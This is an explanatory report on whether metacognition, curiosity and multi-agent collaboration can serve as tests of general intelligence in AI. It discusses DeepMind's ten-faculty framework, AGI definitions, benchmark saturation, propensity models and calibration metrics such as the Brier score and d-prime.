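# Metacognition, curiosity and multi-agent collaboration as tests of general intelligence in AI

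## The three abilities and what a proxy for general intelligence must do

Metacognition, curiosity and multi-agent collaboration are three abilities that researchers have proposed as tests of general intelligence in AI. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own cognitive processes and the ability to monitor and control them. Curiosity is exploration driven by an expected gain in understanding, not only by external reward. In multi-agent collaboration, several AI systems work towards a shared goal, sometimes alongside people. Most standard AI tests give a single system questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. They give no credit for recognising that an answer was a guess, looking into something nobody asked about, or working well with others. Many researchers think general intelligence requires all of these.

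### Basic terms

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent is a language model that takes actions in an environment over many steps, using the results of earlier actions to choose later ones. It may run a program, click through a website or move a piece in a game.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Changing the harness can greatly change the score. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) reported such a gap for one OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) on which an agent has to act, not just answer. This makes it hard to tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the harness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell,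 Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, compares the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. It still recommends testing the whole system, since companies often do not disclose its parts and people will use the model with its harness.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could take over nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's use, coined the term again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book's definition included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. This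 early definition, unlike Gubrud's, therefore included something close to metacognition.

### Three everyday cases

A student shows metacognition by being able to say, before an exam is marked, which answers were solid and which were guesses. Another student may get the same mark without knowing which answers earned it, so you can't distinguish the two students by their marks. The difference shows up in the last ten minutes of the exam, when the first student goes back to the guesses and leaves the other answers alone.

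A child visiting a relative opens an unmarked drawer, though nobody asked her to or promised her a reward. Opening the drawer is exploration, an action that reveals new information about an environment. It is also curiosity, because the prospect of finding out what was inside was enough to prompt it. If an aunt had sent her to look for scissors, she would have made the same movement for a different reason.

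Coordination means fitting one's actions to those of partners so that the group reaches its goal. Two movers carrying a sofa up a narrow staircase, for example, have to match each other's pace, tilt at the same moment and call out before the turn. Strength helps, but two strong movers who pull at different moments will wedge the sofa against the banister. If one of them could have carried it alone, getting it upstairs is little evidence of how well they work together. Similarly, when a team of AI agents completes a task that one agent could have done alone, its success is little evidence of coordination.

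### Why attention has moved to these abilities

Tests of knowledge and reasoning have quickly become too easy for AI models. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on grade-school word problems, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the same problems were easy for the company's best model.

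FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the AI-tracking organisation Epoch AI, shows how short the cycle has become. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original set had 50 problems, 48 of them private, and the hardest questions in FrontierMath take a specialist several days. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. That figure is OpenAI's own, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds it to 98%. Much of the rise came late. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026.

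The scores are not quite comparable. Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven after an audit, but even if all nineteen had been impossible to answer as first written, the July 2025 score would still be only about 8% of the sound problems. In November 2025, Epoch also raised the amount of text a model may read and write per problem tenfold, so later models had more room to work. A greater concern is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives some reassurance. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the opposite of the pattern leaked answers would produce.

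Researchers call a benchmark in this state saturated, but the word has more than one meaning. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated once AI systems had between them solved every problem at least once. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a statistical definition: a benchmark is saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart by their scores and those scores are near the highest that any model has reached. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, and compute an index

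S = exp(−R²),

which approaches 1 as the gap sinks into the noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size. On a test of 400 questions, top scores of 95% and 91% give an index of about 0.78, which they class as high. If the fifth model scored 80%, the index would fall to about 0.11.

Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Among those less than two years old, the share was already 42.9%. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. By this definition, Tier 4 may still separate the leading models, since 量子位 reports scores of 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

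Saturation alone does not show that a test was measuring the wrong thing. Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark can mean that the models have mastered the task. A sceptic can add that the obvious remedy is a harder test of the same kind, and mathematicians have already written one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%.

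The case for testing other abilities is that high scores can hide differences between models. Akhtar and colleagues note that models with the same near-perfect scores may still differ in calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A harder mathematics test would not reveal that difference unless it also recorded confidence. Burnell and colleagues find many useful benchmarks for problem solving and world knowledge but large gaps in coverage of metacognition and social cognition, which they take to include cooperation.

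### Three conditions for a good proxy

Nobody can measure general intelligence directly, so researchers need a proxy, something they can measure in its place. To serve as a proxy, a score on metacognition, curiosity or collaboration should measure the ability it is named after, rise with general capability, and add information that existing scores lack.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The score supports a claim about reasoning only if the word problems require that reasoning and the metric accurately scores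 performance on them. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These weaknesses occur in the field's ordinary work, and tests of the three abilities can go wrong in more ways than tests of arithmetic. A metacognition test that requires confidence ratings in a rigid format may measure whether the model follows the format. In a curiosity test, an agent may find the hidden object in a maze because it saw that maze in training. In a collaboration test, a team may succeed because one member did all the work.

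A proxy's score should rise with general capability. If systems that do well at almost everything else do badly on a test, and weak systems do well, the test is probably measuring something other than general intelligence. This criterion is circular, however. In practice, "general capability" means a summary of existing benchmark scores, sometimes a general factor, which is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. New tests are therefore judged against the same benchmarks whose gaps prompted the search for them.

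Here the demand for a rising score also begins to conflict with the demand for new information. Suppose that a new curiosity test correlates at 0.9 with the average of existing benchmarks across some set of models. A straight-line prediction from that average then accounts for 81% of the variation in curiosity scores (0.9 squared), which leaves 19%. If 10% of the total variation is chance, as a repeat of the test might show, at most 9% can reflect anything the old benchmarks missed. If the correlation were perfect, the test would add no information about those models beyond the existing average.

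A score that has zero correlation with existing test scores provides entirely new information, but so could a count of how often a model uses semicolons. An uncorrelated score therefore needs some other reason to count as a sign of general intelligence. One possible reason is that the ability it measures belongs to general intelligence by definition, or that human cognition depends on that ability. Burnell and colleagues argue from human cognition, but they concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. Another possible reason is that the score predicts something existing scores don't. If a metacognition score predicted which agents would fail at long tasks, and their mathematics scores did not, it would be worth including whatever its correlation with mathematics.

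Psychologists also have a check that helps with intermediate scores, which Bean and colleagues describe as convergent and discriminant validity. A test's results should correlate with those of tests of similar phenomena, and only with those. If several differently built metacognition tests rank models in much the same order, and that order differs from the one on mathematics tests, the metacognition tests probably measure a distinct ability. This would not show whether that ability matters for general intelligence.

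Saturation makes all of these correlations harder to interpret. When the leading models all score between 95% and 98% on the old benchmarks, a new test can look independent simply because the old scores hardly vary. A low correlation among the best models at a given time is therefore weaker evidence of a separate ability than an equally low correlation across a wide range of models.

### Capability and propensity

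So far "ability" has meant capability, or what a system can do. A system also has propensities, which are what it tends to do. A student who knows that an answer is a guess may still bluff, and a mover who could match his partner's pace may prefer to hurry.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is

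P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. A propensity can hurt in either direction, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task, and A rescales the result so that its peak is 1. If u goes to infinity, no amount of the propensity is too much, and the formula becomes the one for capability.

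Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both miss the best option even though either could calculate the averages. The researchers steered six families of language models towards one extreme or the other, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

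Each of the three abilities in this report is related to one or more propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, openness to new experience, intrinsic motivation (acting for the sake of the experience or the information itself) and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge). In tests of metacognition and collaboration, an experimenter can largely prevent the propensity from affecting the result. She can require a confidence rating for every answer, so that a system can't hide its uncertainty by not mentioning it, or give two agents a task that neither can finish alone.

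Curiosity is hard to treat this way. If the tester tells an agent to find out what is in the drawers, the test measures how well the agent explores, which is a capability, but the agent is then exploring because it was told to rather than out of curiosity. If the tester gives no instruction and the agent leaves a drawer shut, the reason is unclear. The agent may have been unable to see that opening the drawer would be informative, or it may have had no tendency to look. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including metacognition and social cognition but not curiosity, and leave a full treatment of propensities to other work.

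The band also means that more exploration is not always better. An agent that never explores misses what it needs, and one that opens every drawer in the house runs out of time. A raw count of exploratory actions may therefore not rise with general capability, even when the best systems explore most sensibly. Instruments for measuring the tendency itself are at an early stage. Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items for particular levels of each propensity and another judge, without seeing the intended range, which levels each item suited. The intended and judged ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checked the items but did not estimate any AI system's propensities. For now, an experimenter studying curiosity has to record separately whether an agent explores unprompted and how much it learns from each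 exploratory action.

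## Theories that place these abilities within general intelligence

Metacognition, curiosity and collaboration can test general intelligence only if they are part of it, and researchers disagree about which abilities are. Some take their list of abilities from human psychology. Others doubt that a list based on humans suits machines, or that judging an AI system requires the idea of intelligence at all.

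### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework draws on psychology and has ten faculties, eight of which they treat as building blocks. Perception takes in information, and generation produces text, speech or actions. Attention directs limited resources to what matters, learning acquires knowledge and skills, memory keeps them, and reasoning draws valid conclusions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Executive functions, such as planning and holding back a habitual response, keep behaviour directed at a goal. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks.

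Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a system needs all ten abilities on their list to be both highly general and highly capable. They call the list a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit it.

One theory divides metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control. Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its limitations, how it learns, what its memory contains and how it tends to behave. A student, for example, may know that she is weak in chemistry, learns best from worked examples, has forgotten the history dates she learned last year and always starts revising too late.

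Monitoring happens during a task and includes estimating the chance that an answer is right, judging how well one has learnt something, noticing one's own errors and recalling where a piece of information came from. Control means using metacognitive knowledge and monitoring to correct errors or choose a better way to learn. A student exercises control when she stops revising a chapter she knows and turns to one she doesn't.

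Metacognition overlaps with other faculties. Burnell and colleagues note that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of world knowledge, and that metacognitive control sometimes counts as an executive function. The overlap with world knowledge creates a problem for test designers. A language model may correctly say that it is bad at counting letters because its training text included articles about language models' difficulty with the task. It would then know a fact about language models in general, and might be wrong about itself if its makers had since fixed the problem.

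Burnell and colleagues place cooperation among the social skills within social cognition, alongside negotiation, deception and persuasion. They define it as the ability to work with others towards common goals, whereas negotiation deals with conflicting goals. The partners can be machines, since the paper describes social cognition as crucial for dealing with "people or other systems". A single score for social cognition could hide poor cooperation if the system scored well enough on persuasion to make up for it.

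Cooperation is also awkward to score for one system at a time. Whether two movers get a sofa upstairs depends on both of them, so to learn what one mover contributes, a tester would have to pair him with many partners and compare the results with what those partners achieve without him.

### What a profile shows

To score a system, testers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty and vary in difficulty and format. Testers should keep the tasks private so that they cannot appear in the system's training data, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

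A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States, because real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each of the ten faculties, and these percentages form its cognitive profile.

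Suppose that a hypothetical system outperforms only 22% of people in metacognition, but between 60% and 96% in each of the other nine faculties: generation, problem solving, reasoning, memory, social cognition, attention, perception, executive functions and learning. Its average is 75, well above the median person. Under the framework, a score below the median in even one faculty still indicates a significant weakness, and the system is likely to struggle in at least some real-world settings.

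An average isn't enough to support a claim of generality, because the claim covers the whole range of abilities, and strength in one often can't make up for weakness in another. If a system checks 100 invoices and gets 94 right but can't tell which ones are doubtful, somebody has to recheck all 100. If a clerk makes the same six mistakes but flags ten invoices as doubtful, including five of the six mistakes, a colleague has to recheck only those ten, and one error gets through. Better reasoning would reduce the number of mistakes the system makes, but a colleague still wouldn't know which invoices to recheck.

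The median is a strict threshold, though. By this rule, about half the human sample has a significant weakness in any given faculty, such as attention. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to correlate, so the true share is higher, but many competent adults would still fall below the median in at least one. The rule is much more convincing for a score far below the median, such as 22, than for one just below it, such as 48.

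Measurement error makes the rule even harder to satisfy. Suppose a system is slightly above the median on all ten faculties, but each estimate has a one-in-five chance of falling below it by bad luck. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask testers to quantify the uncertainty in each score, which they attribute to poor tasks, tasks that fail to isolate the faculty, and variation in a model's answers between attempts.

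### The missing entry for curiosity

The taxonomy does not list curiosity at any level, but it does include related abilities. One is knowledge discovery, a kind of problem solving that covers coming up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. Another is cognitive flexibility, the executive function of switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking, which helps an explorer give up on a dead end. The metacognitive skill of choosing a learning strategy may be closer to curiosity than either, since Burnell and colleagues give the example of switching from familiar material to what one has not yet learnt. A curious child does something similar without a syllabus, but the inclination to do so is a propensity, which Burnell and colleagues would evaluate separately from the ten faculties.

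The case for adding curiosity to the profile is that a system could outperform 99% of people at every task it was told to do and never look into anything else. A curious bookkeeper, by contrast, may wonder why one supplier's invoices always come to round numbers and uncover a fraud nobody asked her to look for.

The interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3 already tests something close to curiosity. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) says the benchmark's tasks reward efficient exploration and the ability to set one's own goals when the objective is unclear. ARC Prize calls the tasks easy for humans and hard for current AI, but GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 scores have made the second claim outdated.

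Burnell and colleagues also leave creativity off their list of faculties. They argue that the quality of a creative product is subjective, that novelty and quality may simply be features of intelligent behaviour in general, and that other faculties on the list already cover the processes involved. Much of this argument also counts against treating curiosity as a separate faculty, since exploring well takes learning, planning and reasoning. In the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone competition, ARC Prize gave first place to a small open-source language model that wrote and ran Python, treating each game as an interactive coding problem. Programming skill may explain much of its success at exploration.

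Too much exploration can be as bad as too little, so there is also no obvious way to rank people or machines by curiosity. Outperforming 90% of people in reasoning is plainly good, but a person or machine that explores more than 90% of people may be exploring too much.

Metacognition overlaps with world knowledge and executive functions but still has its own entry in the taxonomy, so overlap with other faculties can't be a decisive objection. The ranking problem is more serious, but it affects only the tendency to explore. Skill at exploring could be added to the taxonomy under learning or problem solving, with people as the baseline. The tendency to explore unasked would need a separate scale on which the best score is in the middle.

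### A definition that tests little of the three

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different list of abilities several months before the DeepMind framework. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on which test scores rise and fall together across people.

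Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an overall score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. They scored GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

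Metacognition, curiosity and cooperation are not among the ten abilities or the narrower ones under them. The closest to metacognition is avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), which makes up 4% of the total. A sample question asks for the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in South Africa, where he never campaigned. A model might answer correctly by noticing that it has no memory of such a campaign, which would be metacognition, or by knowing where Napoleon fought. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on avoiding hallucinations.

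For social ability, the definition gives 2% to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In one question, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the model has to judge whether she is likely to know. GPT-5 got full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues include other interpersonal skills elsewhere, such as recognising emotion in faces under visual processing. None of these tests requires the model to achieve something with a partner.

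The item closest to exploration is a card-sorting task worth 1% of the total score, in which the model has to discover an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses. GPT-5 scored zero on it. The task tests how well a system learns by trial and error, but the tester has already told it to sort the cards. A system that scored zero on the hallucination, theory-of-mind and card-sorting items could still score 93% overall.

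The list probably has these gaps because it comes from a theory based on statistical analysis of test scores, which can reveal only abilities that the tests require. The standard intelligence tests behind the theory put one person in front of an examiner who asks all the questions, leaving little room for a partner or for unprompted exploration. The gaps are therefore weak evidence that these abilities don't matter. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score, since a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be severely impaired. Like Burnell and colleagues, they recommend reporting the whole profile.

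The older definition in Goertzel's 2007 book required "self-understanding", so a system with no metacognition would fail it whatever its total score. Metacognition had no heading in the 2025 definition and became one of ten faculties in 2026. These changes reflect the different sources each group of researchers used for its list, and no experiment on AI systems prompted them.

### The hackathon for missing tests

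Most of the tests that the DeepMind framework needs do not exist yet. On 17 March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition to build them with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. Its five tracks covered the faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had until 16 April to design a benchmark and run it on leading models. The $200,000 prize fund included $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

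Public competitions are hard to reconcile with the demand for private tests. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), a Kaggle speaker said that open-source results are part of the purpose of Kaggle's hackathons. Anyone can inspect and reuse an open benchmark, but future models may also train on its answers. Testers could keep the design public and write new, private questions for it.

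The available account of the outcome is limited. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the no-code software site nocode.tech, reports that the company Eros GenAI won a grand prize for GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was AI-generated. The complaints don't establish that a model wrote the entry. Even if one did, the entry's value as a benchmark would depend on whether it measured what it was meant to measure.

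*Prajna-Bench* (2026), another entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items each in three independent runs. By the entrant's own figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.58 and Gemma-3-27B, a small open model from Google, scored lowest at 0.30. Google's three models finished in their usual order of strength, with Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma last. This fits a score that rises with general capability, but seven models are too few to show whether it adds anything to existing scores.

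In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon explains why metacognition is hard to test. The obvious method, asking a model how confident it is, may produce a number that is a by-product of how the model generates text or of its later training, with no connection to anything else it does. Even a model trained to state its confidence accurately might not use that confidence when deciding what to do next.

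zxsimon considered using bets instead. Suppose that a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. Answering then pays on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that answers reveals that its confidence is at least that high. The inference assumes that the model is rational, indifferent to risk and trying to maximise its winnings. A cautious model that was 80% sure might decline and look less confident than it was.

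After getting stuck on metacognition, zxsimon turned to executive functions and won a prize in that track with Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games built with a partner. In one game, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, but wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In DeepMind's terms, it monitored its error but failed to control its response. The test of executive functions had therefore also revealed a failure of metacognition, which shows how hard it is to score each faculty separately.

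### Doubts about the human template

Both lists are based on the assumption that abilities found in people are the right ones to look for in machines. zxsimon finds it odd to credit language models with cognitive abilities, since these are skills of a mind and it is debatable whether the models have minds. People and models may look alike if one compares only their inputs and outputs, but their internal workings differ. A practical difficulty is that decades of research connect human test scores with success at work, but little comparable research exists for language models.

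Burnell and colleagues accept part of this. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines. Their taxonomy already departs from the human model by including text perception, since a language model receives text directly rather than through sight or touch, as people do.

The concession makes it harder to say that one weak faculty rules out generality. A system with poor error monitoring might send every answer to a separate checking program. If the combination could do every task an adult can, the weak score would be evidence about how the system works, but not against its generality. Burnell and colleagues can reply that they test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the checker would raise the score. This reply holds if the checker is available during the test and covers the full range of tasks, including those that are hard to check.

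Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop measuring intelligence altogether. They wrote before the DeepMind framework appeared, and their main targets are benchmarks such as the earlier versions of ARC-AGI. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests. Generality is the aim of doing well across a wide range of tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and they cite the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as an example of the search for one. Realism is the belief that a real inner property called intelligence explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only generality, which they define as

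G(M) = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q.

Here f(t) is model M's score from 0 to 1 on task t, Q is the distribution of tasks, and E is the average. If half the tasks are emails, 30% are programming and 20% are travel plans, a model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on them has a generality of 0.79.

Dhar and colleagues argue against intelligence tests by comparing models' results on ARC-AGI with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. A model that does better on one does not necessarily do better on the other. They find a similar mismatch with practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This supports their claim that a puzzle score is a poor guide to everyday usefulness, although a mismatch with LMArena could also mean that voters reward style.

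Their argument that generality can stand alone is less convincing. They imagine three engineers who build sports robots. One trains a robot for handball and badminton and finds that it fails at polo. Another works on all three sports but assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" lies behind them, and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The third pursues generality, also works on all three sports, and succeeds. The example does not explain why the same incompatible demands don't make her robot fail, or how it would cope with a fourth sport.

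Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average can hide important differences. One model might fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails easy ones. They therefore plot a model's success rate ψ against task difficulty h and measure the spread S of the curve around its mean difficulty h̄:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh.

They then take 1/S as a direct measure of generality. For a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, S² is 1/12, so 1/S is about 3.5. For a stronger model that solves everything up to difficulty 4, S² is 64/12, so 1/S is about 0.43. The stronger model is therefore rated one-eighth as general, even though it can do everything the weaker one can and more. The measure needs to be fixed before anyone could use it to rank models.

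A second result has a similar flaw. Dhar and colleagues claim that with n tasks and m questions per task, the error in a model's estimated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). An earlier step in their proof includes an error term that depends only on the number of tasks, but the final formula omits it without justification. If a model's true scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error from the choice of 25 tasks is 4 points (20/√25), however many questions each task contains. With 100 questions per task, the error from the questions alone would be at most about 1 point. Anyone who used their formula would therefore be far too confident about how the model would do on new kinds of task.

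Despite these flaws, evaluators can still judge a model by how well it does across a wide and relevant sample of tasks. But the tasks they choose determine which abilities matter, much as the choice of faculties does for Burnell and colleagues. A model gains nothing by knowing when it is guessing if the sample consists of questions with no penalty for a wrong answer, and its ability to cooperate doesn't affect the result if every task is for one agent working alone.

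Burnell and colleagues agree that anyone deploying a system should test it on the tasks it will perform. They see tests of faculties as a way to explain failures. An average over many tasks might show that an agent fails at long projects, and a profile of its faculties could then suggest whether the cause was poor planning, memory or error monitoring.

They also address the worry about machine minds by scoring what a system can do rather than how it does it. This works well for problem solving, where a solution is correct however the system reached it. It is harder to apply to metacognition, which is by definition about a system's own processes. A model could score well on self-monitoring without using any information about its own state, if it had learned from its training data which kinds of question language models usually get wrong and set its stated confidence to match.

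The profile also does not yet show how much a weak faculty matters in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will struggle in complex dealings with people. They call these expectations theoretical and say researchers still need to test them.

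## Experiments that score a model's confidence against its answers

In a common experiment on metacognition in language models, the experimenter asks questions with known answers, measures the model's confidence in each answer it gives, and checks how closely confidence matches correctness. There are several ways to define a match, and a model can score perfectly by one definition and no better than chance by another.

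### Where the confidence comes from

An experimenter can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, repeat the question to see how often the answer stays the same, or look at the probabilities behind the answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the L tokens of an answer:

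confidence = (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given everything before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets −0.51, the same as an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each.

The way a model is asked for its confidence affects the result. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Yale University and the University of California, Irvine, describes an experiment in which Dai asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. More than three-quarters of the replies fell on three numbers, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that have to put their confidence into words are mostly overconfident, although Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models could give well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions.

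Token probabilities offer a finer scale, but they partly reflect how fluent the wording is. Cacioli counts any internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones as monitoring, much as researchers do with animals. A high score therefore shows that the information exists inside the model, but not that the model can use it. Tasks such as the Delegate Game, in which a model decides whether to answer a question or hand it over, test separately whether it can.

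### Calibration error, Brier score and the area under the curve

To find the expected calibration error, an experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and weights each gap by the size of the bin:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

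Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better on both. The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1.0 means every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

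Two invented models, adapted from an example of Cacioli's, show how far the three measures can diverge.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 90% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | always 90% | 80% when right, 60% when wrong |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.36 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.168 |
| Area under the curve | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A's confidence matches its accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. Model B is underconfident by 0.2 on the 60% of answers it gets right and overconfident by 0.6 on the 40% it gets wrong. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.36, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.168.

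Model B's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so a user who keeps only the answers given at 80% gets no wrong ones. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, which leaves the user no way to filter out its mistakes. Model B still scores worse on two of the three measures. A user can easily fix this by reading "80%" as certainly right and "60%" as certainly wrong, which reduces both the calibration error and the Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't improve Model A, because 90% is already the best single number for a model that is right 90% of the time.

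Someone who has to act on every answer is still better off with Model A, because it is right more often. Calibration also matters wherever people believe the stated confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The area under the curve would be 1.0, but anyone who believed the 99% would trust every wrong answer.

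### Separating self-monitoring from skill at the task

The area under the curve, a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, is also flawed, because it depends on how good the model is at the task. Suppose a model has to decide whether somebody has deleted a "the" from a sentence. In signal detection theory, each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, and the model answers "deleted" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Mistakes cluster near the cut-off. As the evidence gets stronger overall, right answers move further from the cut-off and become easier to tell from mistakes, even if the model is no better at judging itself.

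The strength of the evidence is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 2. A model more inclined to call sentences altered might have rates of 93% and 31%, but its d′ would still be about 2, because d′ separates skill from bias towards one answer.

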